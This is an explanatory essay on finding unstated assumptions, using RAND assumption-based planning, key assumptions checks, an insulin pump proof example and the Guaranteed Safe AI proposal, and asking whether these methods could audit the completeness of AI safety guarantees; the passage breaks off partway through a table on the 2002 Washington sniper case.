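# Finding unstated assumptions: assumption-based planning, key assumptions checks and pre-mortems as audits of AI safety guarantees

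## What is an unstated assumption, and why can a proof leave some out?

An assumption is a statement about the world that must be true for a plan, judgment or guarantee to hold, whether or not anyone has written it down. Military planners, intelligence analysts and business strategists have long known that an unwritten assumption can make a good plan fail, and they have procedures for finding such assumptions. Computer scientists can sometimes prove mathematically that a machine will behave safely, and some want such proofs for advanced AI systems. But a proof of this kind guarantees safety only if its assumptions are true, and the written list of them may be incomplete. To judge whether the planners' procedures could find the missing assumptions, we need to distinguish those a computer can find unaided from those it cannot find at all.

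### Stated, unrecognised and suppressed

In *Assumption-Based Planning*, the handbook of a method he helped to develop at the American research institute RAND, James Dewar works through the plan for a romantic dinner on a restaurant patio. If the planner writes down that both people are free on Friday and that the restaurant has a table outside, those are stated assumptions. The planner may also assume, without ever thinking about it, that the guest will enjoy the seafood menu. That assumption is unstated because nobody noticed it, which makes it an unrecognised assumption. If, in an addition to Dewar's example, the planner knows they can pay only if a friend repays a loan by Thursday but leaves this out of the plan because it is embarrassing, that is a suppressed assumption.

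Someone who reads only the written plan cannot tell these two apart, since both are absent. But they call for different remedies. A direct question or a penalty for concealment may reveal the loan. Neither will reveal the seafood, because the planner isn't hiding it, so somebody has to look for it.

Dewar points out that an organisation can forget an assumption it once stated, because the plan worked and its premises became part of standard procedure. Planning can also create new unrecognised assumptions. In his business example, a company responds to a rival's cheaper production by rebuilding its own factories. Its strategy now depends on interest rates staying stable for three years, although interest rates were not part of the threat it set out to analyse.

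Most unstated assumptions deserve no attention. Any significant plan has dozens or hundreds of them, by Dewar's estimate, including "the sun will rise tomorrow." An assumption is dangerous when it is both load-bearing and vulnerable. It is load-bearing if its failure would force a significant change in the plan or void the guarantee, and vulnerable if a plausible event could make it false within the period that matters. The assumption that the sun will rise is load-bearing but hardly vulnerable. The assumption that the guest likes seafood is both, and one question at the time of the invitation would have settled it.

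### A guarantee is an if-then statement

A safety guarantee is a proof that a system meets a safety specification, given a world model and a list of assumptions. The world model, $M$, is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. Call the assumptions $A$ and the specification $S$. The guarantee then has the form

$$M, A \vdash S$$

which reads: from $M$ and $A$ together, one can derive that the system satisfies $S$. If $M$ misdescribes the surroundings, or if something in $A$ is false, the derivation is still valid. It just no longer tells anyone whether the real system is safe.

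In AI, a prominent proposal for guarantees of this form comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper by seventeen researchers. They argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a dangerous system, because testers can miss serious failures: OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Their alternative has three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification describes, also in mathematics, which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. For a self-driving car, the world model would include other road users, the weather and the car's own components, and the specification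 would be a ranked set of driving rules. (Whether anyone could do this for highly capable AI is in dispute.)

A guarantee "relative to the world model" depends on the model being right, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. They answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by saying that every strategy for safe AI rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model "simply makes these assumptions explicit". They also show how to discount a guarantee for doubt about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, then a system with a proof covering $n$ steps should satisfy its specification in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. A controller that acts every five minutes takes about 105,000 steps in a year, so the bound for the year is about 90% if $\epsilon$ is one in a million and about 35% if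 it is one in a hundred thousand. Someone has to supply a value for $\epsilon$, and that value has to allow for ways the model could be wrong that nobody has thought of.

So the reply seems right about whatever the modellers put into the model, and much less clearly right about what they left out.

### The pump that never overdoses

People with type 1 diabetes must take insulin, and many wear a pump that delivers it. Too much can kill within hours. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a certain pump never overdoses its patient.

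Let $I_t$ be the insulin active in the patient's body at step $t$, let $u_t$ be the dose the pump delivers at that step, and let $k$ be the fraction of active insulin that the body uses up between one step and the next. The world model is one equation:

$$I_{t+1} = (1-k)\,I_t + u_t$$

The specification is that $I_t$ never exceeds a limit $L$, say 10 units. The pump cannot measure $I_t$ directly, so it keeps a running record, $J_t$, which starts at zero when the patient switches the pump on and follows the same equation. The pump does not deliver any dose that would raise $J_t$ above $L$.

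The record therefore never exceeds 10. To conclude that the insulin in the body never exceeds 10 either, the engineer needs $I_t \le J_t$ at every step. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$I_{t+1} - J_{t+1} = (1-k)(I_t - J_t)$$

so a gap between body and record shrinks over time but never changes sign. Everything depends on the start. The proof needs $I_0 \le J_0$, and since the record starts at zero, it needs the patient to have no active insulin when the pump goes on. The engineer forgot to write that down.

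A verifier helps here because the proof fails without the missing premise, and a good tool returns a counterexample. In it, a patient injects 4 units by hand and then switches on the pump, whose record reads zero. The pump permits 10 units at once, so with $k$ at 0.05, the body now holds 3.8 + 10 = 13.8 units. The engineer sees the problem and adds the premise to the list, and the proof succeeds.

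That premise matters for real insulin pumps. Omnipod's *Important Safety Information* tells users of one pump to ask their healthcare provider how long to wait after a manual dose before starting automated delivery. Tandem Diabetes, another manufacturer, warns that a software update resets its pump's record of active insulin to zero, so the pump could then prompt the user to take too large a dose.

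Attempts at formal verification have also found real faults. Vašíček, Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Early Validation of High-level System Requirements with Event Calculus and Answer Set*, translated the written requirements for a hospital pain-relief pump into logic and used a solver to search for circumstances that would break a safety property. The solver found a violation that can lead to an overdose, and the people who wrote the requirements confirmed the problems the team had found. *Inductive Certificate Synthesis for Control Design* (2018) describes how an engineer can respond to a failed proof by changing the device instead of adding an assumption, for instance by lowering the maximum dose it can give.

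Now suppose the patient wears two pumps. The second one delivers $v_t$ units at each step, and the true equation is

$$I_{t+1} = (1-k)\,I_t + u_t + v_t$$

The engineer's proof depends on $v_t$ being zero. But $v_t$ is not among the engineer's variables, so no step mentions it or fails without it, and the verifier accepts the proof. Had the engineer included $v_t$ but forgotten to require that it be zero, the proof would have failed, as it did over the starting dose. The choice of variables hides the premise. The premise is still implicit in the first equation, which leaves no room for any other source of insulin, and a person can extract it by asking what the equation rules out. The verifier does not make this check, because it takes the equation as given.

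A patient could plausibly wear two working insulin pumps at once. Omnipod's instructions for its original system warn that a pump may go on delivering insulin if the user has not properly deactivated it, and tell users to remove the old pump before applying the new one. The pain-relief model has a similar limit. Its central quantity is the total drug the pump has delivered, which stays constant while the pump is off, so a painkiller that a nurse gives by mouth would not change it.

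A proof can also leave out a premise by using one symbol for two quantities. In the engineer's equation, $u_t$ is both the dose the pump's software orders and the dose that reaches the patient. Garden, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of atmospheric pressure change during flight on insulin pump delivery*, put 26 pumps through simulated flights in a pressure chamber. Set to 0.6 units an hour, the pumps delivered 0.60 units more during a 20-minute ascent than they would have on the ground, because falling pressure makes air bubbles form and expand in the insulin cartridge, whatever rate the software has set. A patient already at the 10-unit limit would go over it, and nothing in the proof would explain how.

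Garden and colleagues also examined records from seven pilots who wore pumps on 1,081 flights, and none of the readings taken in flight showed dangerously low glucose. In a simulation of sudden decompression, however, infusion sets without their pumps expelled an average of 5.6 units of insulin. The assumption that the dose delivered equals the dose ordered is false on an ordinary flight, apparently without harm, but it could become load-bearing if the cabin suddenly loses pressure.

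### What better modelling can do

Engineers can expose some of these premises by adding variables to the proof. In *GlucOS*, Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024) describe an insulin delivery system they built, whose critical parts they verified and which one person used in full for months. The software receives only a sensor's reading of the patient's glucose. For the proof, the team added a ghost variable, which exists only for the prover, to represent the patient's actual glucose. A model with only the reading would have left out sensor error. With both variables, the proof needed a limit on how far the reading could be from the actual glucose, and the team took error bounds from the sensor's manufacturer.

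They also check the model while the system runs. If the patient's glucose falls at least 30 mg/dl per hour faster than predicted, the system stops delivering insulin. Over 90 days of one user's data, the mismatch was that large 9.0% of the time. The team reviewed the most recent week with the user and traced all five of the longer episodes to exercise. The assumption that the body responds as the model predicts is evidently false quite often. This kind of check could in principle react to a second pump that nobody had imagined, because it measures the outcome rather than the cause. But it would react only after the insulin was in the body and could not be removed. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise recommend monitoring AI systems for signs that the world model is inaccurate.

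They also suggest making the world model deliberately pessimistic. The engineer could let $v_t$ take any value up to some maximum and demand a proof that covers every case, which would force a tighter limit on the first pump. This helps only if the engineer has already thought of $v_t$. The most extreme level on their scale of world models uses no model and requires the specification to hold in every possible world. No insulin pump could meet that requirement, because a world with a second pump is possible.

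### Two meanings of a complete list

A claim that a list of assumptions is complete can therefore mean either that the list is sufficient for the proof, so that $S$ follows from $M$ and $A$ alone, or that it is sufficient for the real system to be safe. In the second sense, if everything on the list is true, the system does no harm of the kind the specification is meant to exclude in any situation that could plausibly arise in use. A proof checker can settle the first claim mechanically, but no program can settle the second, because that requires comparing the list with the world, and the program has only the model. With its added premise about the starting dose, the engineer's list is complete only in the first sense.

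Both senses appear in Dalrymple and colleagues' paper. They praise other safety-critical industries for making developers specify every premise "needed to deduce" that a system meets society's risk thresholds, so that regulators can challenge those premises. Read literally, this covers only the premises that the proof needs, and a regulator who received the engineer's list would find no second pump on it to challenge. But under their definition of a guaranteed safe system, the world model should also cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification. That requirement is about the world, and people have to check it because the verifier cannot.

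Adding the line "the world model is accurate in every respect that matters" would make any list of assumptions complete. Venugopalan and colleagues do something close to this when they say they assume the sensor and pump hardware to be correct and secure. Strictly speaking, that covers the extra insulin on a climbing aircraft, and their system uses one of the three pump models in the pressure chamber. But nobody would learn from their assumption that flying could be a problem. An assumption this broad doesn't give regulators anything specific to dispute or tell operators what to watch for. A useful list has to name its assumptions one at a time, which makes it possible to leave some out.

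From here on, "completeness" has the second sense, that nothing load-bearing is missing, because that is what a patient or a regulator cares about. Three procedures might test for it. Assumption-based planning takes a finished plan, works back to the assumptions under it, and prepares for the failure of those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. Dewar, Builder and colleagues set it out for the US Army in *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993). In a key assumptions check, intelligence analysts list every premise their judgment needs and challenge each one. In a pre-mortem, a team is told that its plan has already failed, and each member writes down why.

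All three methods exist to improve plans and judgments, and none of them certifies that a list of assumptions is complete. Finding a hidden assumption makes a plan better even if ten more remain, but a single missed assumption can void a guarantee. Dewar writes that a planner who uses his method cannot hope to identify all the ways in which a plan could fail, and he suggests showing the finished list to outsiders with the caveat "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of."

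## How does RAND's assumption-based planning find assumptions?

In 1987 the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command, which develops the Army's methods of fighting, was trying to work out how the Army might have to fight thirty years later. In this exercise, called Army 21, it had been extending current trends to predict the most likely future. This method works less well the further ahead one looks, and a plan built on one forecast may fail if the forecast is wrong. Ben-Horin and Schwarz's *Army 21 as the U.S. Army's Future Warfighting Concept* described projections over thirty to forty years as "necessarily highly speculative".

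James Dewar and Morlie Levin, who were helping the Army from RAND, started with a plan the Army already had and asked which assumptions about the world the plan relied on. *Assumption-based planning for Army 21* (Dewar and Levin, 1992) reported the results. In 1993 Dewar, Builder, Hix and Levin set out the method for other planners, and Dewar's 2002 book added what they had learned from applying it elsewhere.

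The 1993 report calls an assumption "important" where the book calls it "load-bearing", which is clearer. For example, the Army has spent a great deal on preparing to fight alongside allies, but it would operate the same way if it fought alone on some occasion. The assumption that it will have allies is therefore important to the Army but not load-bearing.

### Five steps from a finished plan

The method begins by listing the plan's assumptions. All later steps depend on this list, because planners cannot watch for the failure of an assumption they have not noticed.

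Planners then ask which assumptions are vulnerable before the planning horizon, the furthest date the plan considers. Without a horizon, every assumption is vulnerable. To answer, they need a list of events that could happen, including ones they don't expect. The Army 21 team built its list with a Delphi exercise, a way of polling experts in rounds so that no one person dominates. Participants imagined waking from a thirty-year sleep and having to guess the Army's missions. Before guessing, they could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. People ask about changes they think possible, so the team took its events from the questions. One question was whether the United States still acted as the world's policeman, which the team matched with the assumption that the Army would keep a primary role in maintaining global stability.

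Sixteen people, all at RAND, began the exercise and fourteen finished it. The team did the matching through discussion, and Dewar and his co-authors say they had no systematic procedure for it. They warn against keeping only the most likely events. For example, the Army had long assumed that it would have large forces in Europe. That assumption could have failed because European governments asked the forces to leave, American voters wanted the troops home, or an enemy overran the continent. Instead, the threat itself disappeared, which Dewar and his co-authors concede planners would not have picked as the most plausible change.

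For each vulnerable assumption, planners next choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that show the assumption becoming more or less likely to fail. Some signposts are easy to find. If the plan assumes that American long-range weapons will stay effective, a demonstration of technology that defeats precision guidance is a good signpost, because planners know roughly how long a demonstrated technology takes to reach the field. Signposts for the assumption about the Army's global role were much harder to find. One conflict settled by the United Nations without the Army would prove little, and workshop participants could not name any single event that would be conclusive.

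A shaping action is meant to keep an assumption true, or sometimes to make it fail if the planners would prefer that. To protect the assumption about long-range weapons, the workshop recommended research into defeating countermeasures an enemy might develop. A hedging action prepares the organisation for an assumption to fail. To find hedges, planners imagine in some detail that the assumption has already failed and ask what they would wish they had done. The 1993 report gives the example of Royal Dutch/Shell, which was considering an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic. The case for the platform depended on gas prices staying high. Shell's planners imagined a reforming Soviet Union selling cheap gas to western Europe, and the company made an extra effort to cut the platform's cost.

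Whether planners should act at once depends on how much warning they will have. They can wait if a signpost would leave enough time to respond. If there would be no warning, they can wait only if a response would still help after the assumption has failed. Neither condition holds for a second insulin pump, because any warning comes too late to act on, so the method helps only if the assumption is on the list before the patient puts on the second pump.

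### Reading assumptions out of a plan

Some assumptions are easy to list because the planners wrote them down or a higher headquarters told them what to assume. To find the unstated ones, Dewar and his co-authors look at the actions an organisation plans to take and ask what must be true of the world for those actions to be right.

The question works only when the plan makes a real choice. Asking it about "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" uncovers almost no assumptions, because no army would set out to produce bad soldiers. Asking it about "We will stress offensive operations" is more useful, because an army could reasonably stress defence. The planners must believe something about the expected enemy, terrain or weapons that makes attack look like the better choice, and that belief is the assumption to write down.

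The team learned this from a failure. They had applied the method to Army planners' ranked list of every modernisation the Army might want, regardless of cost. Because the list provided for almost anything that could happen, it revealed very little about what the planners expected. After the Army cut the list to fit a budget, it reflected a much narrower view of the future, and the team judged it ready for the method.

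The engineer who wrote an equation for a single insulin pump made a choice of this kind. So somebody who thinks to ask the question about the equation as well as the pump's software could in principle find the premise that the verifier missed.

An answer to the question is only a suggestion until somebody supports it with evidence. Suppose an auditor tells the planners behind an Army concept that it assumes effective long-range weapons. They may dispute this, so the auditor goes through the documents and notes where the concept relies on those weapons, how it would suffer if they did not work, and whether the documents discuss what to do in that case. If they don't, that counts as evidence that the concept makes the assumption. Dewar and his co-authors also recommend talking to the planners, reading their speeches, testimony and earlier studies, and listening at meetings.

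Planners can also work backwards, from events to assumptions. They imagine a change in the world and ask whether the plan would survive it. If it would not, they have found an assumption to add. The authors think this is especially useful for finding unstated assumptions. People outside the organisation may be better at imagining the events, but inferring assumptions from the plan itself requires detailed knowledge of it.

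RAND advises against cutting the list of assumptions early. It sets no maximum length, though it says 2,000 assumptions are clearly too many, and it wants the organisation's leaders to approve any cuts. It is particularly concerned about judgments that people have come to treat as facts, which a planner tidying the list would probably delete first.

The method can also uncover suppressed assumptions. One Army concept depended on a separate Army still existing in fifteen years, which RAND classed as a suppressed assumption. RAND takes no position on whether such assumptions should stay suppressed, and suggests only that planners review them from time to time, in private if necessary. That may be enough for an organisation checking its own plan, but a regulator relying on someone else's guarantee needs to see the suppressed assumptions.

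### The Army 21 list

For Army 21, the team examined the AirLand Battle-Future Umbrella Concept, a September 1990 draft on how the Army would fight up to fifteen years ahead. Its developers at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, had just finished a stage of the work and were available for interviews. Dewar and his co-authors call this situation ideal.

The team drew about two dozen assumptions from the documents, then discussed them with the concept's developers until both sides agreed on a list of 23. The documents stated fifteen of these and left eight unstated.

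The 1993 report prints only nine of the 23 assumptions, some stated and some unstated. They include the assumptions that the enemy might come from anywhere, that the Army would conduct joint operations with the other services, that the United States would have at least rough parity in long-range weapons, and that its long-range weapons would be effective. The report concludes in retrospect that, of the nine, only the unstated ones were arguably important as it defines the word. Elsewhere it gives the assumptions about parity and effectiveness as examples of unstated ones. It says the concept would be "seriously undermined" if the long-range weapons turned out not to work.

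The workshop considered four assumptions judged both load-bearing and vulnerable. They were the two about weapons, the one about the Army's role in global stability, and the assumption that the concept covered most of what the Army would be doing. For each, participants imagined a world in which it had failed. Dewar writes in his book that finding the assumption about an American lead in long-range weapons led to changes in the doctrine, which then explicitly addressed the importance of keeping that lead.

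More than a third of the assumptions that the concept's developers agreed they were making were missing from what they had written, and in the published sample the missing assumptions were also the important ones. This is worrying for anyone auditing a guarantee whose developers listed their own assumptions. A small outside team found the missing assumptions by reading and asking questions, which suggests that an outside audit can be useful even when the developers are competent and cooperative.

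The unstated assumptions may have looked more important because planners write down what they have argued about, while the plan rests most heavily on whatever nobody thought to argue about. But the way the team made the list could also have produced the pattern. The team listed stated assumptions however trivial they were, but listed an unstated one only if an auditor thought it worth mentioning, which would leave out the trivial ones. Unstated assumptions would look more important than stated ones in any list made this way. The people who judged the sample were also the ones who had found the unstated items, which could have affected their judgments.

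The counts also don't show how much the team missed. The team agreed on 23 assumptions, but the concept may have had many more of similar importance. Nobody searched the same documents with a different method, or with no method, so we can't tell how much of the result came from the method and how much from able people reading carefully. The developers' agreement is also weaker confirmation than it may seem, because a planner can hardly deny that his plan assumes his weapons will work.

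### Supplying the missing "therefore"

In 1995 Major General John Ellerson, the Army's director of strategy, plans and policy, asked RAND to test a newer concept called Force XXI. For this job, Dewar, Isaacson and Leed developed a more mechanical way to search for assumptions, which they describe in *Assumption-Based Planning and Force XXI*.

A typical plan describes what the world will be like in one part and what the organisation will do in another. This makes each part easy to check for consistency, but it hides which action responds to which expectation. To find the assumptions and actions in the main Force XXI document, the RAND team searched for the word "will" (more than 470 occurrences), then looked for any they had missed in sentences with words such as "must" (93 occurrences). They sorted the results into assumptions about the world and actions by the Army, using judgment to merge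 similar ones. Then they tried to link each assumption to an action with "therefore", a word the document itself used five times.

Some assumptions had no action attached, which often meant the Army still had a decision to make. The document said, for example, that operations other than war, a category that includes peacekeeping, would need a lot of people, but not where those people would come from. When an action had no assumption attached, somebody presumably had a reason for it that the document did not give. The concept called for better measures to prevent fratricide, the accidental killing of soldiers by their own side. The team inferred that the Army expected widely dispersed troops to have more trouble telling friend from enemy, and the public to tolerate fewer casualties. Dewar's 2002 book covers both operations, "disassembling" a plan and "rationalizing" it, in the chapter on finding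 assumptions.

A machine-checked proof already passes this test, because every step in it has a reason. The technique would be more useful on the documents around the proof. Omnipod's instruction to remove the old pump before applying a new one is an action that no assumption on the engineer's list explains. Anyone who tried to connect the manual to the proof with a "therefore" would quickly notice that a patient could be wearing two pumps at once.

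The Force XXI search produced 51 stated and 21 unstated assumptions. The Army sent the list to 36 of its planning units for comment, and the 30 that replied added about three dozen more unstated ones. RAND did not check these additions with the concept's authors, so some may not be assumptions of the concept. But if even a few are, the method's developers missed them despite reading the documents closely and interviewing the authors.

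The planners often disagreed about whether an assumption was true. One unstated assumption RAND found was that the less time between detecting a target and shooting at it, the better. One respondent called this "most definitely correct", and another called it dangerous because somebody still has to decide whether to shoot. This kind of search can reveal that a plan depends on an assumption without establishing whether the assumption is true.

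There was more consensus on which assumptions were both most important and most vulnerable. Thirteen stood out, and most of them were stated in the Army's own documents, so the pattern in the Army 21 sample did not recur. The two exercises used different documents and different judges, and two exercises are too few to show which pattern is typical.

Perhaps the most useful finding about Force XXI was that the concept handled operations other than war badly. Respondents commented that six of the unstated assumptions might hold in general war but would not hold in these operations. One of the six was that operations would have clearly defined objectives that ordinary military means could achieve. The document mentions peacekeeping repeatedly, but much of it was written with a different kind of operation in mind. Dewar and colleagues concluded that this was Force XXI's greatest vulnerability.

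### What the authors do and don't claim

Dewar and his co-authors admit that a search may miss assumptions, since it is "clearly not possible to know when you have them all". They say the list tends to grow more complete with each planning cycle, because assumptions stay on it unless events overtake them. They also argue that finding every potentially important assumption in one cycle matters much less than working on the most important ones already found.

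For an army this is probably right. Its planners have limited time, and they will do more good by preparing properly for four failures than by listing forty. If they overlook something this year, they may find it next year, quite possibly before it does any damage. An army can also change a doctrine that turns out to be wrong, although it may suffer heavy losses if it discovers the mistake in a war.

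The argument does not carry over well to a guarantee, which needs every load-bearing assumption to be true. Suppose a list is missing eight of them, and an audit has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The audit would be an excellent planning aid, since it would find more than seven of the eight on average. But the chance that it finds all eight is $0.9^8$, or about 43%. An equally good, independent second audit would raise this to about 92%. However, the second audit might not be independent, because the same people, or others with the same training, are likely to overlook the same things.

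Manufacturers can revise guarantees too. If the first failure is mild and somebody reports it, the manufacturer can add the missing assumption to the list before anyone is badly hurt. But the first failure may be the very harm the guarantee was supposed to rule out, such as an overdose, and a revision may then come too late for that patient.

The authors also acknowledge that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method works, and that following a single plan over the years can't either, unless a competing plan runs in parallel. They propose a more general test, whether planners find the method useful, and call it a success by that measure. This seems a fair test of a planning aid, but passing it is weak evidence of completeness, because planners might be equally grateful for a method that found a tenth of their unstated assumptions and for one that found nearly all of them.

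In his book Dewar adds that nobody can easily count the surprises a method has prevented. What he can report is that a typical application identifies at least one or two unstated assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. In one case, late in 2000, a manufacturing company's plans appeared to assume that the economic boom would simply continue. The head of planning was taken aback when Dewar's team pointed this out, and agreed that the company should think about a downturn. The market fell before it had finished doing so. This is decent evidence that the method finds real gaps, but a count of what it found says nothing by itself about how much was left. (There are statistical ways to estimate that, but most need separate lists from several searchers, and the 1993 report gives only one agreed list.)

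The method's developers produced all of these figures. Echevarria proposed adapting the method to test another American military concept, rapid decisive operations, and Iley and Bil's *Towards a Proposed Process to Manage Assumptions* compared it with other methods in the literature, but neither measured its recall. To measure recall, someone would have to try the method on a plan whose assumptions they already knew, and preferably give the same plan to a second group without the method.

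### Letting a computer look for failures

Assumptions can also fail together. If a plan has $M$ assumptions, each with one way of failing, there are $2^M - 1$ combinations of failures. For the 23 assumptions of Army 21, that is more than eight million. Dewar and his co-authors decided to consider each failure separately unless someone could show that a particular combination needed attention, because planners who tried to consider every combination would never finish. This is sensible for planners, but it could miss two failures that a safety guarantee would survive separately but not together.

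RAND researchers later developed robust decision making, a method that uses a computer to search for combinations of conditions under which a plan fails. It needs a simulation model of the plan and its surroundings. Analysts give each uncertain quantity in the model a range of values instead of a best guess. The computer runs the plan under thousands of combinations of these values and records the runs in which the plan misses its goals. A statistical procedure then looks for a simple description of what the failed runs have in common. A city's water plan, for example, might fail when demand rises by more than a certain amount while rainfall drops below a certain level. The plan therefore assumes that this will not happen, whether or not anyone has said so. The analysts can then revise the plan and run it again.

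The insulin pump shows what such a search could add. The engineer's equations use the same rate, $k$, for how fast insulin is used up in the patient's body and in the pump's record. Suppose the engineer gives the body its own rate, varies both that rate and the amount of insulin active at the start, and has the simulated pump deliver as much as its software permits. The search would find failures whenever the patient starts with active insulin, a problem the engineer already knows about. It would also find failures whenever the body uses insulin more slowly than the record assumes. If the record assumes 5% per step and the true figure is 4%, the pump delivers insulin until its record reaches 10 units, then adds 0.5 units at each step to keep it there. The insulin in the body climbs towards $0.5 / 0.04 = 12.5$ units, while the record still reads 10.

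That second condition is a load-bearing assumption missing from the engineer's list. But the computer could find it only after the engineer had split one symbol into two, and only if the range for the body's rate went below 5%. The search covers only the quantities in the model, over the ranges somebody chose, so it can't test the effect of a second pump until a person thinks to add one. One way to think of such additions is to ask what assumptions lie behind each choice in the model. Intelligence analysts use another method, the key assumptions check, which starts from a judgment instead of a plan.

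## What is a key assumptions check, and does it improve analysis?

Assumption-based planning identifies a plan's assumptions from its actions. An intelligence judgment such as "Egypt will not attack Israel this year" contains no actions, so analysts who run a key assumptions check work from the judgment itself. The check is one of the structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step procedures that make an analyst's reasoning visible so others can examine it. American intelligence agencies have promoted these techniques heavily since their mistaken judgment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. It is disputed whether the techniques improve analysis, and there is very little evidence about the key assumptions check in particular.

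### Linchpins

In the 1990s Douglas MacEachin ran the CIA's Directorate of Intelligence, which writes the agency's assessments. According to *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, he had earlier worked on arms control with policy officials who told him bluntly which analysis helped them and which did not. He promoted linchpin analysis, which gave two academic ideas tougher names because many people at the CIA disliked academic language. Key variables became "drivers", and hypotheses about the drivers became "linchpins". Linchpins were the assumptions under an argument, and analysts had to spell them out.

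An intelligence failure from 1973 shows what a linchpin is. Jack Davis, who spent half a century at the CIA, describes it in an essay in Bruce's *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (2016). Israel had all but destroyed Egypt's air force in 1967. CIA analysts believed Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, would not start a war he was bound to lose, and that Egypt needed several years to rebuild its air force before attacking. In MacEachin's terms, the state of the air force was the driver, and the belief that Egypt would wait to rebuild it was the linchpin.

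So when Egypt and Syria mobilised, the analysts thought they were either holding exercises or guarding against an Israeli attack. On 6 October they told Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, that war was unlikely, hours after he had learned from other sources that it had begun. Sadat had planned all along to counter Israeli aircraft with Soviet missiles, and his government had encouraged the belief that he needed the air force before going to war.

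MacEachin set up workshops for managers on linchpin analysis, commissioned notes on analysts' methods, and had the directorate's performance tracked, according to *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. The CIA's list of these notes (2001) includes one called "Articulation of Assumptions".

But stating a linchpin assumption does not test it. The belief about Egypt's air force must have been fairly well known among the analysts of 1973, and they could have put it at the top of every assessment and still believed it.

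### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. The Senate's intelligence committee concluded that most of the major judgments were overstated or unsupported by the underlying reports, in a passage quoted in a RAND review of analysts' methods.

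In 2005, a presidential commission usually called the WMD Commission found that analysts had been too attached to their assumptions about Saddam Hussein's intentions. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and deceived UN inspectors in the 1990s, so analysts assumed that it still had such weapons and was hiding them. By the commission's account, they came to treat this assumption as a fact. When they found little sign of weapons, they took that as evidence of how well Iraq concealed them, and they ended up demanding proof that the weapons did not exist. An assumption held in this way is very hard to correct, because almost nothing people might observe would count against it.

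The commission also complained that many finished reports were "loosely reasoned" and "ill-supported", and called for analysts to strengthen the way they think, research and evaluate evidence (quoted in Lengbyer, 2014).

If the agencies had failed because nobody tested a premise, a procedure for testing premises looked like the obvious remedy. In 2004 the CIA held "stand-down" sessions where analysts and managers discussed the standard of their work. Congress passed an intelligence reform act the same year that requires analysts to use structured techniques, according to Stephen Coulthart's *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*. Artner, Girven and Bruce's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2017) reports that by 2014 the Defense Intelligence Agency was training all its new analysts in four of these techniques, and Marine Corps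 intelligence had worked with RAND to develop 28 models and techniques for the battlefield.

The CIA's school for analysts had produced a primer on the techniques by March 2008, when the Defense Intelligence Agency issued a companion to it. The US government published the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* in March 2009. It covers twelve techniques, beginning with the key assumptions check. To show why analysts need them, it lists seven assumptions that turned out to be badly wrong, including that Japan would avoid all-out war in 1941, that China would stay out of Korea in 1950, that the Soviet Union would not put nuclear weapons in Cuba, and that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes in 2003.

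This list contains only failures. Davis points out that events mostly continue in the direction they were already going, so experts' habitual assumptions usually produce satisfactory judgments. An analyst who challenged every assumption would have questioned many true ones for each false one that led to a failure like Pearl Harbor.

### Four steps

*Key Assumptions Check*, a summary of the technique, gives the steps in order:

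1. Write down the current judgment where everyone in the group can see it.
2. List all the premises, stated and unstated, that must be true for the judgment to be valid.
3. Challenge each premise. Why must it be true, and does it hold under all conditions?
4. Cut the list to the premises that really must be true, and consider what information would show that one of them is false.

The check is most useful at the start of a project. Analysts can also run it before they commit to a judgment, or when a group has worked on a subject so long that it may have settled into a fixed view.

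Analysts ask some standard questions about each assumption. They ask whether the judgment would change significantly if the assumption proved wrong, which tests whether it is load-bearing, and what circumstances might undermine it, which tests whether it is vulnerable. They also ask whether it could have been true in the past but be less true now. If analysts had asked this about the assumption about Iraq's weapons, they might have noticed how much of their confidence came from what Iraq had done years before. If they had also tried to name the information that would prove the assumption false, they might have noticed that they were explaining all such information away. It is harder to say whether they would then have changed their judgment.

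Most of this procedure covers what to do with assumptions already on the list. The list's completeness depends on how well the group identifies its premises, and the instructions offer little help with that beyond asking what must be true. RAND's planners had somewhat more guidance, since they knew to look for real choices in a plan and to supply a missing "therefore".

Suppose a group applies the check to the judgment that the insulin active in a pump user's body never exceeds 10 units. It would probably list the premises that the patient starts with no active insulin, that the body uses insulin as fast as the pump's record assumes, and that the pump delivers the dose its software orders. Challenging these could be productive, since someone who asks whether the pump delivers the right dose under all conditions might well think of its use on an aircraft. But none of the three premises leads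 naturally to the possibility that the patient is using a second pump, so somebody has to think of that while the group is still writing the list.

Cutting the list can also do harm. A premise that need not be true doesn't belong there, but people can misjudge which premises those are. A group that has never heard of anyone wearing two insulin pumps may well delete "no other source of insulin" because it seems to add nothing. RAND tells planners not to cut early for much the same reason.

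### The Washington sniper

In October 2002 a sniper killed ten people in and around Washington over about three weeks. The primer's worked example starts from the view that the sniper was a single white man with military training who drove a white van. A check breaks this description into five assumptions and assesses each:

| Assumption | Assessment in the example | The truth |
|---|---|---|
| The sniper is male | Highly likely but not certain | He was |
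| He is acting alone | Highly likely but not certain | He had an accomplice |
| He is white | Likely, but there is some risk in ruling out others | He was Black |
| He has military training | Possible, but not a good enough reason to exclude untrained suspects | He had served in the US Army |
| He drives a white van | A credible witness, but more than 70,000 white vans registered in the suburbs | He drove a blue Chevrolet Caprice |

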